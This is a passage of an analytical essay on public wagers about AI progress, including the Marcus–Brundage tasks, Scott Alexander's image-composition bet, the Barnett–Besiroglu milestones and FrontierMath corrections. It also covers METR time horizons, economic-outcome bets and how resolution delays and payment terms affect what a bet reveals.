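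The mathematics task shows how much an amendment can help. It originally required a system to convert "arbitrary" proofs from the mathematical literature into symbolic form. The mathematician Daniel Litt raised concerns and discussed them with Ernest Davis, the computer scientist who had framed the task. A proof may rely on a long chain of earlier results that nobody has converted, so a system might have to convert much of a field to convert one paper.

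The amended test uses twenty papers from different areas of mathematics. Their proofs may quote only results that existing symbolic libraries contain, or that a system can trace back to those libraries by reading no more than *N* additional pages. A system has to convert all twenty, so one that converts 95% of such papers correctly would pass only 36% of the time (0.95²⁰). This is now the most definite of the ten tasks, but the bettors left *N* "TBA" and gave the judges the final say.

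Marcus, one of the bettors, wrote in September 2026 that, as far as he knew, no AI had yet succeeded at any of the ten tasks. He wrote this in a list of first reactions to OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra, which a contributor copied into gleem's *On Progress Toward AGI*, a thread on Physics Forums. He called his reactions very tentative and said he would like to see whether Astra could make progress on the tasks. An outsider can't check his claim against the terms, because they don't specify how many novels a system has to understand to succeed at task 2.

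### What the odds and the donations reveal

If Brundage expected at least to break even at these odds, he put the chance of eight successes at 91% or more. To accept the bet, Marcus only had to think the chance of fewer than eight was above 9%, so the bettors were right to warn readers in a note not to infer his beliefs from the odds.

Marcus didn't state a probability, but Metaculus forecasts provide a rough substitute. In a January 2025 copy of Metaculus' *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage*, 54 forecasters gave Marcus an 83% chance of winning. If Marcus's view implies a 17% chance of eight successes and Brundage's implies 91%, success would provide 2.4 bits of evidence for Brundage and failure 3.2 bits for Marcus. The Olympiad bet could provide one bit at most. On a related question, Metaculus forecasters gave AI a 99% chance of reliably answering questions about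 a novel before 2030, so they evidently expected Brundage to lose because of the harder tasks or the earlier deadline.

Both men also promised to donate their full amounts whoever wins. If Brundage wins, he will still give away $20,000, but to a charity he has chosen, so the bet decides who directs the money. This doesn't change his break-even probability, as long as he would have made the donation anyway. Suppose he thinks a dollar given to Marcus's charity does half as much good as a dollar given to his own. Losing then costs him the equivalent of $10,000 and winning gains him the equivalent of $1,000, so the odds are still 10 to 1, but his incentive is weaker. If he liked Marcus's charity nearly as much as his own, he would lose very little by being wrong, and his willingness to bet would be weaker evidence of what he believes.

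### Five pictures by June 2025

Scott Alexander's own bet had much more exact terms. In June 2022, OpenAI's image generator DALL-E 2 could draw the objects in a request but often got the relations between them wrong. Asked for an astronaut holding a fox wearing lipstick, it might put the lipstick on the astronaut. Alexander expected larger models to solve the problem. Vitor, a reader of his, thought a real solution would require an internal model of the world, and offered to bet. Alexander described the bet in Astral Codex Ten's *My Bet*, where he argued that critics kept naming tasks that supposedly needed true intelligence, and that the next model would then perform them.

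The terms fixed the exact wording of five requests. In paraphrase, they asked for:

1. A woman in a library, in stained glass. A raven sits on her shoulder and carries a key in its beak.
2. A factory scene in oils, in which a man looks at a cat in a top hat.
3. A child crossing a desert on a llama whose tail has a bell on it, as digital art.
4. An astronaut in space who is holding a fox, with lipstick on the fox, as a 3D render.
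5. A farmer inside a cathedral with a red basketball in his hands, as pixel art.

On 1 June 2025, Alexander would choose the best image model then available, and the two would use it to generate ten images for each request. He would win if, for at least three requests, one or more of the ten images was correct "in every particular". The loser would pay $100. If they disagreed, the pseudonymous writer Gwern would decide.

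Three months later, Alexander announced in Astral Codex Ten's *I Won My Three Year AI Progress Bet In Three Months* that he had won, crediting Google's Imagen with the cat, llama and basketball requests. Parti, another Google model, had managed two requests and got a third right only on the eleventh image. The terms allowed exactly ten, so there was no need to argue over whether the third counted.

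The terms were less help in judging Imagen's images. The model would not generate people, so Alexander replaced them with robots. He accepted one robot as a farmer because it wore a little hat, and he thought the substitution had made the request harder. Earlier in the same post, he had denied DALL-E 2 a point because its farmer stood in front of the cathedral instead of inside it.

His readers objected, and Surge AI, a company that employs people to label data and evaluate models, asked ten of its raters to score the images. Nine approved the best picture of the cat. They split evenly over the llama, because some of them saw a globe where Alexander saw a bell. None recognised a farmer, and most of the basketballs looked orange. When other raters compared Imagen's farmers with DALL-E 2's, without knowing which model drew which, they slightly preferred DALL-E 2's. The raters also noticed that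 "looking at a cat wearing a top hat" was ambiguous, because the man could be the one wearing the hat. Alexander gave up his claim and agreed to wait until 2025.

He was not the only person to score the later models:

| Date | Model | Alexander's count | Other people's count |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2022 | DALL-E 2 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| September 2022 | Imagen | 3 of 5 | 1 of 5 |
| January 2024 | DALL-E 3 | 2 of 5 | 2 of 5 |
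| Late 2024 | Imagen 3 | 3 of 5 | 4 of 5 |
| June 2025 | ChatGPT 4o | 5 of 5 | Gwern agreed that Alexander had won |

In the January 2024 test, Surge AI had to decide whether an astronaut was "holding" a fox that floated in front of him. The company asked people who had not seen the request to describe the image, and they described a floating fox. Traders on prediction markets had given a 62% chance that the company would award Alexander the win by the end of 2023, and some were furious when it didn't. In late 2024, *Checking in on Scott's composition image bet with Imagen 3*, a post on the forum LessWrong, found four successes using only four images for each request. Alexander counted three, enough to win, in a similar but not necessarily identical set of images. He couldn't reach the head of Surge AI for an independent opinion, so he let the bet run.

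The final test was much less contentious. In Astral Codex Ten's *Now I Really Won That AI Bet*, published in July 2025, Alexander reported that ChatGPT 4o had satisfied all five requests on its first attempt. Gwern agreed, and was willing to call the basketball red because the whole image had a yellow tint. The ball's colour was still open to question after three years, but it no longer affected the result. Vitor would have lost even if any two of the five pictures had been rejected.

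Vague terms matter most when the score is close to the threshold. A larger test reduces the problem, because one disputed picture is worth 20 percentage points in a set of five but only one in a set of a hundred. Alexander and his critics might also have avoided the first argument by reading the terms literally, since the terms described a test on a single day, 1 June 2025, rather than a deadline for passing. A bet on success "by" a date gives the "yes" side a new chance with every model released before then, while a bet on a test "on" a date gives it only one chance.

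### When the benchmark changes

A threshold on a published benchmark can still lead to these arguments. Nobody has to decide whether a ball is red, but the grader relies on answers that people wrote, and those answers can be wrong.

Epoch AI maintains FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematical problems. A typical problem takes a specialist several hours, and the hardest take days. Tiers 1 to 3 form the base set, and Tier 4 contains the most difficult problems. On 12 June 2026, Epoch AI released a second version that addressed errors in 147 of the original 350 problems (42%). According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* (2026), the update corrected 123 problems in the first three tiers and 12 in Tier 4. It also removed five problems from the first three tiers and seven from Tier 4, leaving 338 in the full set.

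Backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems* reports that scores rose while the ranking of models stayed broadly the same. *FrontierMath v2* (2026), a blog post by the consultancy Digital Applied, gives the best Tier 4 score as 88%, about ten points higher than on the first version of the benchmark. The consultancy is not a primary source, but the corrections could easily explain a rise of that size. Suppose a model had solved 32 of the original 50 Tier 4 problems, or 64%, and none of the 32 were among the seven that Epoch AI removed. The same answers would give it 32 out of 43, or 74%. If the old answer key had also wrongly rejected its answers to four of the remaining problems, its score would be 84%.

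Suppose that in January 2026 Ana bet Ben that a model would score at least 70% on Tier 4 by the end of the year. After the update, the same answers could lose her the bet on the first version of the test and win it on the second. Ben could argue that they had bet on the test as it stood in January, and Ana could argue that nobody would knowingly bet on a faulty answer key. Both arguments would be reasonable, and the 70% threshold would not settle which version counts.

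Errors in a benchmark can also make a bet impossible to win. If ten of fifty official answers are wrong, a perfect mathematician scores 80%, and a bet that a model will reach 90% loses. FrontierMath's first version probably had a smaller share of errors than that, given how well the best models did on it, but people who bet on very high scores could not have known this in advance. The problem also occurs outside mathematics. METR has revised its published task horizons, and some coding benchmarks have contained tests that reject correct programs.

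### Clauses that close the gaps

Two people who bet on a benchmark can prevent most of these disputes with five clauses.

1. **Version.** The terms should name the version of the benchmark and say what happens if its owner corrects it. Keeping the original version preserves the test on which the parties based their probabilities, and a corrected version measures ability better. Ana and Ben might agree to use the original as long as the owner still publishes scores on it, and the corrected version after that. They should also date and keep their own terms. A Manifold market on the Marcus–Brundage bet initially followed an earlier draft, and Surge AI gave Alexander's stake as $3,000 instead of $100.

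2. **Evaluator.** The terms should specify whose score counts, with which harness and how many attempts. Epoch AI, for example, lets a model run Python code on FrontierMath problems and gives it up to a million tokens, the small pieces of text that models process. After 660,000 it forces the model to submit an answer. A company that tests its own model may allow a larger budget.

3. **Ties and missing results.** "At least 80%" settles who wins at exactly 80%, but not whether 79.6% rounds up. If the evaluator publishes several runs, the terms should say whether the best one counts or the average. They also need a rule for a model that nobody has tested by the deadline. One option is to allow the evaluator another 60 days to test models released in time, and to count an untested model as a failure after that.

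4. **Judge.** The parties should name a person before they bet, and a substitute in case that person becomes unavailable. Alexander and Vitor had Gwern, but the independent raters who volunteered in 2022 were out of reach when Alexander wanted them again. It also helps to limit what the judge decides. Whether a published score refers to the right version is a question that most judges would answer in the same way, unlike the question of whether a novel deserves a Pulitzer.

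5. **Void clause.** This cancels the bet if the measure is withdrawn, changed or impossible to read, and no other clause provides a result. Both parties then keep their money, and an observer learns nothing about who was right.

A void clause can also favour one side. Owners tend to retire a benchmark when models score too high for it to separate them, which is when someone who bet on high scores should be winning. In Ana's earlier bet at even stakes of $100, she puts the chance of "yes" at 70% and expects to gain $40. Suppose she thinks there is a 30% chance that a model will reach the threshold and the owner will then retire the benchmark before the deadline. If the clause cancels the bet whenever the benchmark disappears, her chance of winning falls to 40%. Her chance of losing is still 30%, so her expected gain falls to $10. She and Ben can prevent this by agreeing that a qualifying score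 settles the bet on the day the evaluator publishes it, whatever happens to the benchmark afterwards.

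## Whether the benchmark measures what the parties dispute

Ana and Ben can write flawless terms and settle their bet without an argument, but still be no closer to agreement about AI if the score has little to do with what they disagree about. A benchmark's validity is the degree to which it measures what the parties dispute.

Suppose the parties disagree about whether AI will do most office work by 2035. A model might pass their chosen test without being able to do office work, because the questions are easier than people believe or because office work requires abilities that the test leaves out. AI might also take over office work without passing the test, if the test includes skills that office work rarely requires.

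If a model has a 95% chance of passing a benchmark in a world where AI will do most office work by 2035, and a 90% chance in a world where it won't, a pass gives only log₂(0.95/0.90), or about 0.08 bit, of evidence that AI will do most office work by then. A failure gives a full bit of evidence against it. If Ana and Ben still disagree widely about the chance of a pass, a pass would show which of them forecasts benchmarks better, but hardly anything about the future of office work.

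### Seven milestones against short timelines

In April 2022, a post on LessWrong gave a chance of more than 30% that AI would reach extremely dangerous levels of capability within three to seven years. It urged the leaders of effective altruism, a movement that funds work on AI risk, to raise the alarm. Matthew Barnett and Tamay Besiroglu thought the claim was strongly overstated. In *A concrete bet offer to those with short AGI timelines* (2022), Barnett and Besiroglu offered to bet up to $1,000 against it. They listed seven milestones:

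1. A model scores above 80% in every subject of MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering academic and professional subjects.
2. A company trains a single model with more than 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, or with computing that would cost $1 billion to rent.
3. A model scores above 90% on MATH, a set of problems from high-school competitions, without a calculator.
4. A model solves more than 80% of the competition-level problems in APPS, a programming benchmark, with one attempt at each.
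5. An AI wins gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad.
6. A robot loads and empties an ordinary dishwasher reliably, breaks nothing and takes less than 120% of the time a person needs.
7. Tesla's self-driving system makes fewer than one major mistake per 100,000 miles.

Barnett and Besiroglu would win if no more than one of these milestones happened by the deadline. Their opponents could bet at even stakes with a deadline of 1 January 2026, or at 3 to 1 in Barnett and Besiroglu's favour with a deadline of 1 January 2030. The offer also allowed for repeated two-year contracts. A reader, Tomás B., took the first bet, $500 against $500. Nathan Helm-Burger took the second and risked $1,500 to win $500, so he would break even on average if the probability of two or more milestones was 75%.

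Barnett and Besiroglu's offer was riskier than the list suggests, because they would lose if only two of the seven milestones were met. If each milestone had a 30% chance of being met by the deadline, independently of the others, the chance of two or more would be 67%. Even at 23% each, it would be about 50%. Advances in AI tend to arrive together, which lowers these figures, but Barnett and Besiroglu could have thought every milestone unlikely and still have offered a bet they would probably lose. The two easiest milestones would decide their bet, whereas the hardest tasks matter most in the later bet between Marcus and Brundage, where eight of ten tasks must succeed.

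Barnett conceded on 16 March 2023, almost three years before the first deadline, and Besiroglu conceded on 23 December. When Barnett conceded, it was not clear that any milestone had been met. OpenAI had just released GPT-4, which averaged 86.4% on MMLU, but the terms required more than 80% in every subject, and readers did not have the scores by subject. Barnett expected to lose anyway, and wrote that he didn't look forward to years of people declaring victory early.

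### Reading the problems before betting on them

The MATH benchmark was the first to change Barnett's mind. The best score when he wrote the bet was 6.9%, and the benchmark's creators had described the problems as difficult. In mid-2022, Google's Minerva model scored about 50%. Barnett had previously seen only the examples that people chose for their blogs. When he downloaded the problems and looked through them, he found that many required only putting numbers into a standard method. He later put the share of such problems at about 80%, so a model that solved all of them would need only half of the rest to reach 90%. He also realised that the 6.9% came from GPT-2, a small and already outdated model, and that the creators had fine-tuned nothing larger.

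Barnett lowered his chance of winning to about 50% for the 2026 bet and 25% for the 2030 bet. Those are the break-even probabilities for his side, so he no longer expected to profit from either. He mainly concluded that MATH was surprisingly easy, rather than that language models were surprisingly good at mathematics. One of his opponents thought this excused him too easily. The opponent argued that if models that existed in April 2022 could already do so much of MATH, people had been underestimating those models, which was itself a reason to expect faster progress. He offered a second bet that would replace MATH with something closer to what Barnett had thought it measured. Barnett knew of no other good dataset and declined.

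In a later retrospective, Barnett found poor reasoning behind almost every item on the list. The APPS grader runs each program on a set of test cases, and DeepMind had reported in its paper on the AlphaCode system that incorrect programs could pass all of them. If a third of incorrect programs passed, a model that wrote correct programs 70% of the time would score 80%.

The computing threshold was close to the level that large training runs would reach if the trend continued. The computing they used had been doubling every six months. At that rate, it would double seven more times in three and a half years, growing by a factor of 128. Barnett calculated that he would easily lose this item if the trend held. A more serious problem was that the item measured how much computing a company used to train a model, not what the model could do.

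Barnett was probably too critical of MMLU. Each question has four options, so a model that guesses every answer scores about 25%, and Barnett concluded that 80% would not indicate high competence in any subject. But a model that knows 73% of the answers and guesses the rest scores 80%, so guessing adds only seven points. A reader pointed out that people without special training score about 35% and experts about 90%. The trend in scores was the stronger reason to expect this milestone, and Barnett thought scores would pass 90% within a few years.

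For the Tesla milestone, Barnett had wanted something like human-level driving, but had not considered that most drivers cover well over 100,000 miles in a lifetime. Readers asked why only Tesla counted, when another company such as Waymo might reach the milestone first. For the Olympiad, he had relied on Christiano's early overestimate of how hard a gold medal was.

The dishwasher task would require a robot to handle dishes it had not seen before, with errors in fewer than 1% of tests. The original poster on LessWrong didn't accept that an AI had to be able to do this to be dangerous. He had in mind a system with extraordinary skill at software engineering but little more understanding of the physical world than existing models. He would therefore not be reassured if robots still failed the task in 2029.

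Barnett's mistakes were common. Planned Obsolescence, a newsletter about AI, describes a 2021 contest in which superforecasters predicted the best scores for June 2022. They expected 57% on MMLU, and the result was 68%. On MATH they expected about 13% and thought a score above 20% extremely unlikely, but the result was 50%. Jacob Steinhardt, the machine-learning professor who organised the contest, had expected even slower progress on MATH. His forecasts a year later were much better, so people can learn to predict these scores. Barnett's experience suggests that reading fifty of the questions before choosing a threshold is an easier first step.

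### Why Barnett conceded the bet but not the argument

A reader told Barnett that he should now accept the claim he had bet against. The reader argued that if slow progress would have counted against short timelines, then Barnett's early loss should count in their favor. Three to seven years from 2022, the reader added, meant 2025 to 2029. Barnett's median date for transformative AI was still 2047. Someone who had followed the bet could suspect him of changing what it was supposed to show after he lost.

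Barnett answered that people mean different things by AGI. In two years, his median had moved from about 2030 to 2025 for AI that scores very highly on college exams, and from about 2070 to 2047 for AI that radically transforms the human condition. He expected regulation, war and other setbacks to cause a long delay between impressive software and a transformed world. The most likely date in his forecast was around 2034, but the chance of long delays made the median much later.

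The lost bet was only part of the reason for the 23-year shift. Barnett said in 2022 that the surprise on MATH had brought his median forward by just a few years.

The other reading of the episode is that the milestones never stood for the disputed claim. Barnett said as much before he had lost anything. When he announced who had taken the bets, he wrote that he expected to lose the 2030 one but took it because he thought his chance of winning was above 25%. In the same comment, he described a huge gap between AI that does well on benchmarks and AI that has a large effect on the economy.

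The bet could have refuted short timelines but could do little to confirm them, so someone who bet against them and lost did not have to change their view much. Suppose that in 2022 a person gave dangerous AI by 2030 a 5% chance and two or more of the milestones a 60% chance, and that dangerous AI could not arrive without at least two of them. Once two have happened, that person should raise the 5% to 0.05/0.60, or about 8%, because the outcome provides about 0.8 bit of evidence. If fewer than two had happened by 2030, the probability should have fallen to zero.

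That clears Barnett of moving the goalposts, but it also shows a flaw in the offer. He and Besiroglu had presented the bet as a way to make their disagreement with the LessWrong post concrete. A win would have strongly supported their side of the disagreement and a loss would have done little to weaken it, but readers could learn this only from the comments. Bettors can avoid this problem by publishing, alongside the terms, the probability they would give the larger claim after a win and after a loss.

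### Odds that both sides could accept

Some readers thought the offer did not contradict the post. The post had given a strong event a probability of just over 30%. To take the 2030 bet, the post's author would have had to think a weaker event was more than 75% likely. One commenter said he roughly agreed with the post and would still refuse the bet, and that these positions were consistent.

Whether he was right depends on *x*, the probability of reaching at least two milestones in a future without dangerous AI. Assuming again that dangerous AI would bring at least two milestones with it, someone who gives dangerous AI by 2030 a 30% chance puts the chance of two or more milestones at 0.3 + 0.7*x*. This exceeds 75% only if *x* is above 64%. Someone who thought *x* was 50% would arrive at 65% and should turn down the bet, even if they agreed with everything in the post.

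Barnett replied that the milestones fell well short of AGI, so anyone who believed the post should think them much more likely than 30%. He added that the even-odds bet for 2026 did challenge the post's prediction of obvious changes within about three years. The commenter granted that the milestones were somewhat more likely than AGI, but thought 70% was a big jump from 30%. The commenter had the stronger argument about consistency. Barnett's premise also held up well, but this worked against him, because the milestones turned out to be easier than either of them had assumed.

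Barnett also chose benchmarks because he considered them fairly neutral between people who expect a "fast takeoff" and people who expect a slow one. The first group thinks a fairly simple AI could improve itself into something far beyond human ability, perhaps before AI has had much effect on the economy. The second group thinks AI will first have to automate a wide range of work. A bet on economic growth would therefore suit only the second group, but both expect high benchmark scores before AGI.

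Neutrality made it easier to find opponents, but a milestone that both groups consider equally likely can't help anyone choose between their views. Benchmarks could still help decide between the views of people who expected AGI at different dates, if they also expected different scores. Barnett expected a late date mainly because he expected a delay between high scores and economic change, and no score can measure that delay.

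### Betting on economic outcomes

Two people who disagree about AI's effect on the world could bet on that effect directly, so they wouldn't have to argue about whether a benchmark is a good proxy for it. But the outcome may take a long time to arrive and may have causes other than AI.

In 2010, the journalist Timothy B. Lee and his friend Ryan Avent made a bet of this kind about the future of autonomous vehicles. Lee won when it came due in March 2026, as *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) mentions. For almost sixteen years, nobody could use the bet to judge which of them understood the technology better.

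Bets on company revenue can be settled sooner. Remmelt Ellen and Marcus Abramovitch used revenue thresholds in their bet on whether there would be an AI market crash. Revenue is more likely than a test score to reflect what customers find useful, but it is still an indirect measure of capability. Suppose competition cuts the price of a task by 75% and customers buy three times as many tasks. Revenue then falls by a quarter even though AI is doing far more work, and a bettor who expected AI to disappoint might win. A recession or a rise in interest rates could have a similar effect. Revenue could also make AI look more capable than it is, because companies may spend heavily on AI for several years before finding out whether it helps them.

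A crash would also leave much of the dispute about capability unsettled. Internet use kept growing after the dot-com crash of 2000. If investors are 30% likely to abandon AI when technical progress is slow and 15% likely when it is fast, a crash is 1 bit of evidence for slow progress, and no crash is 0.28 bits of evidence for fast progress. These amounts are respectable compared with the Olympiad bet, but they depend on two probabilities that the parties probably dispute as well. Someone who thinks the AI boom is a bubble could expect a crash whether progress is slow or fast.

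Economic outcomes, then, are the right thing to bet on in a dispute about the economy or the stock market. People who disagree about what AI systems can do need a more direct measure of those systems, and since September 2026 companies have begun to publish one.

### Benchmark horizons and records of real work

OpenAI's September 2026 post *Research acceleration* reported how often coding agents succeeded at tasks that the company's researchers gave them. An automated classifier sorted the tasks by how long a person would have needed and judged the outcomes. It left out tasks with uncertain outcomes. Google later published a similar chart for a single period, and OpenAI released an update in November.

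In *The Real World vs the Graphs* (2026), the technologist and writer Ramez Naam compares these records with METR's task horizon, which comes from a benchmark. He found that the length of task agents complete 80% of the time was about nine minutes at Google and about sixteen at OpenAI. The OpenAI figure includes an upward adjustment for ambiguous or impossible tasks and for faults in the agents' tools.

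To estimate current models' results on the benchmark, Naam used the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines scores from many benchmarks into one number. Among the models METR has tested, a five-point increase in the index is associated with roughly a doubling of the 80% horizon. The resulting estimates were about nine hours, or 33 times OpenAI's figure, and about six hours, or 41 times Google's. The original *AI 2027* scenario, a well-known forecast of very rapid progress, was more than 100 times too high.

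If Naam is right, a bet on METR's horizon is a poor way to settle a disagreement that is really about the automation of research. Ana might win because the horizon passed a week, even though agents at AI companies were still failing at half-hour jobs.

In a January note on the limits of its method, METR (2026) had already warned that its tasks differ from ordinary work in several ways, including that they are well defined and need little knowledge of an existing project. METR explained that the problem is hard to fix because developers can train models on almost any task that a computer can grade, so models tend to do better on such tasks than on work in general. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* points to an early sign of this in METR's original paper, where no model succeeded at more than 30% of the messiest half of the tasks, the half that most resembled real work. Those models are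 now old.

METR has since added longer and more open-ended tasks in an update titled *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that models remained weaker on tasks that called for judgment. When asked to design new AI evaluations, the models produced none that METR's staff considered useful. They were also worse than humans at scoring philosophical arguments.

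The direction of Naam's finding is therefore credible, but a factor of 33 probably overstates the difference in ability. Part of the gap comes from the unit, because METR's human times come from generally skilled programmers, and Naam notes that an expert in the relevant field might be up to ten times faster. A task that counts as ten hours on METR's scale might count as one hour inside OpenAI, which would reduce the factor from 33 to 3.3. The human times are also uncertain. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, calculated that a systematic error as large as the usual spread between people would move every horizon by a factor of 2.3, up or down. Together, the two corrections would account for most of the gap, though it is generous to apply both in full and in the same direction.

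The 80% level causes a second difficulty. Suppose 15% of researchers' requests are impossible as stated, however short they are. An agent then has to complete 94% of the possible ones to succeed at 80% overall, and only very short tasks are that easy. Naam's adjustment for OpenAI tries to remove this effect, and he reports that changing the size of the adjustment doesn't change his conclusions much. But the horizon in minutes could still be sensitive to small changes in the success rate. Fithian (2026) found in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* that METR's tasks barely get harder for AI as the time humans need rises from 2 to 30 minutes. Both of Naam's figures fall inside that range. If the same is true of tasks at OpenAI and Google, such a change could move the horizon from nine minutes to twenty-five.

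Naam's other claim is that the gap is growing. Between June and October, he writes, OpenAI's internal 80% horizon rose much more slowly than the benchmark trend or *AI 2027* would predict. Longer tasks give a different impression. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* gives these success rates for work without human intervention:

| Human time | March 2026 | October 2026 |
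|---|---|---|
| 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |

By October, agents did better on four-to-eight-hour tasks than they had in March on tasks half as long. Their October success rate fell by 11 points when task length doubled, so by rough extrapolation it would have reached March's 23% after about one more doubling. The task length at which agents succeed 23% of the time therefore doubled about twice in seven months. The rule of five points per doubling predicts 1.6 doublings over that period if the index rises by 14 points a year, as Epoch AI estimates, and 1.9 if it rises by 16.4 points a year, the rate OpenAI measured internally, according to the Russian technology site iXBT in *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). On tasks of several hours, OpenAI's agents therefore seem to have improved about as fast as the benchmarks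 imply, although from a much lower starting point.

According to the same article, OpenAI warns that researchers choose what to delegate, and that their choices may have changed as the models improved. This affects both calculations. Agents succeeded at 79% of requests to monitor a training run but at only 25% of requests to write code for the systems that run finished models. If researchers made equal numbers of the two requests, the overall rate would be 52%. If three-quarters were for monitoring, it would be 66% with the same model. Changes in delegation can also lower the rate, because researchers who trust their agents may hand over harder work. A benchmark avoids this problem because its tasks stay the same from one model to the next.

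Evidence from inside Anthropic also suggests that progress is getting faster. In November 2026, METR assessed how much AI was speeding up research there (*Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*). Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* reports METR's central estimate that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI speeds up the development of its successors.) Outsiders can't check much of the reasoning, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR considered most informative. Naam cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that increased spending and other inputs appear to explain much of the acceleration. METR's estimate also measures the speed of progress on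 a capability index, whereas Naam's ratios measure the level that agents have reached in daily work, so a model can be improving twice as fast as before and still fail at one in five sixteen-minute jobs.

A writer called Mouthy Infidel criticised the commentator Richard Hanania, arguing that the exponential trends in METR's horizon, the ECI and another benchmark imply very short timelines. Hanania replied in *The Frontier Is Much More Jagged Than You Think*, using Naam's chart to argue that such graphs can mislead. He observed that people who regard AI as a normal technology prefer market indicators, while those who expect it to bring unlimited prosperity or destroy the world listen to people in the industry. The two writers could agree on next year's METR horizon and still disagree about whether it implies short timelines.

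The parties would do better to bet on the success rate for four-to-eight-hour tasks at OpenAI, for example that it will reach 60% by October 2027, with a rule for what happens if the company changes its method. That rate is much closer to what they dispute than a benchmark score. However, OpenAI's researchers choose the tasks, its classifier grades them, and the company decides whether to publish the result.

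## How quickly a bet should resolve

Barnett and Besiroglu bet against a LessWrong post about the years up to 2029, but the longer of their two bets runs until 2030. Winning that bet would therefore have reassured people only after the period they were worried about had ended. One reader of the offer wrote that if Barnett and Besiroglu were going to lose, nobody would learn from it until it was "dangerously late", and that a warning has to leave people time to act.

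A bet can inform a decision only if it resolves before the decision is due. A foundation that will set its AI budget in twelve months can't use the result of a bet that resolves in thirty.

### What waiting costs the bettors

A distant deadline also changes who is willing to bet. In the bet that runs to 2030, Helm-Burger risked $1,500 to win $500. Another reader complained that such terms would lock up a bettor's money for eight years for a "measly 33% return". That is about 3.7% a year, compounded, and only for a bettor who is certain to win. If the same $1,500 could earn 5% a year elsewhere, it would grow to $2,216 in eight years, more than the $2,000 a winner would have. At 3% it would grow to $1,900, and the bettor would need a 95% chance of winning to break even, up from 75% if interest is ignored.

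A delay before a bet resolves deters bettors on both sides, as Page and Clemen (2013) show in *Do Prediction Markets Produce Well-Calibrated Probability Forecasts?* Suppose a contract costs *p* and pays 1 if an event happens, and that money kept elsewhere would grow by a factor *g* before the contract resolves. Someone who gives the event a probability *q* should buy the contract only if *q* is above *p* × *g*, bet against the event only if *q* is below 1 − (1 − *p*) × *g*, and otherwise stay out.

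Ana and Ben still put the probability at 70% and 40%. If they each deposit the same stake for a year and could have earned 5% a year on it elsewhere, Ana should bet only if her probability is above 52.5%, and Ben only if his is below 47.5%, so they can still bet. If the bet takes eight years to resolve, Ana would need more than 74% and Ben less than 26%, so neither should accept, even though they disagree as much as before.

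Bettors can avoid this cost by not depositing their stakes. *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026) sets out a bet on whether, in any quarter up to the end of 2033, US real GDP per person will be at least 15% above the highest level recorded up to a year earlier. The philosopher William MacAskill and two others staked $60,000 on "yes", and the economist Benjamin Moll and Andrew Ho staked $240,000 on "no". Under the terms, the bet is "an honor commitment backed by reputation", and the amounts rise with consumer prices. All five can keep their money invested until somebody has to pay.

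In exchange, the winners have to trust that the losers will be able and willing to pay as late as 2034. Even getting people to commit to a bet can be hard. *Long Bets as Charitable Giving Opportunity*, an essay on Gwern's website, considers challenging people who have posted predictions on Long Bets, a site for public wagers lasting at least two years. It predicts that most of them would back out, argue about technicalities or delay.

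Money may also be worth less to the winner by the time it arrives. Someone who expects a catastrophe won't expect to be able to spend their winnings afterwards, and someone who expects vast wealth may not need them. Let *v* be the value of a dollar won relative to a dollar lost, after allowing for the chance that the loser doesn't pay. For a person who risks *a* to win *b*, the break-even probability of winning is *a*/(*a* + *v* × *b*).

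MacAskill risks $10,000 to win $40,000, so he would normally break even with a 20% chance of winning. If a dollar won after explosive growth were worth half as much to him, he would need a 33% chance, and if it were worth a tenth as much, he would need a 71% chance. Two terms reduce this problem. The bet settles as soon as official statistics show a qualifying quarter, and Moll would pay MacAskill's winnings to a charity working on AI safety or similar risks, which might need the money more than ever.

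A refusal to bet on short timelines is weak evidence that someone doubts them. One reader told Barnett and Besiroglu that people who expect dangerous AI soon have little use for money in 2030, so the odds would have to change a lot before a lack of takers could count as evidence against short timelines.

*Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* (Chow, Halperin and Mazlish, 2023) applies this reasoning to the whole economy. People who expect to be much richer want to borrow now, and people who expect to die have little reason to save, so both beliefs should raise real interest rates (summarised in Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?*, 2025). In an earlier post, Chow and colleagues observed that 30- to 50-year real interest rates were low and concluded that either transformative AI is a long way off or markets are badly underestimating how soon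 it will come. Investors can check these rates today instead of waiting decades for a bet to resolve, but two people who disagree about AI timelines will probably also disagree about which explanation is right.

A long bet also leaves more time for an unrelated event to decide it. One person was willing to take Barnett and Besiroglu's 2030 terms if a deliberate slowdown by the major AI companies would void the bet. Someone else asked whether OpenAI had already met that condition by spending months testing GPT-4 before releasing it, and the first person wasn't sure.

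### Payment in advance

The best-known remedy for worthless winnings is to pay the pessimist first. In a bet announced in Caplan (2017), Caplan paid Yudkowsky, the pessimist, $100 at the start. If AI outside human control has not ended the world before 1 January 2030, Yudkowsky will pay Caplan $200, adjusted for inflation.

Caplan's *My End-of-the-World Bet with Eliezer Yudkowsky* gives the full terms. Caplan wins if biological humans are still "running around on the surface of the Earth", and neither man may argue that the world is a simulation or that an AI is deceiving everyone. Caplan also wins if somebody deliberately ends the world with an AI under their control. If Yudkowsky dies, his main heir takes on the debt, provided they inherited more than $200 from him. Yudkowsky also had Caplan announce that Yudkowsky strongly preferred the world to survive and was trying to exploit Caplan's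 record of winning bets.

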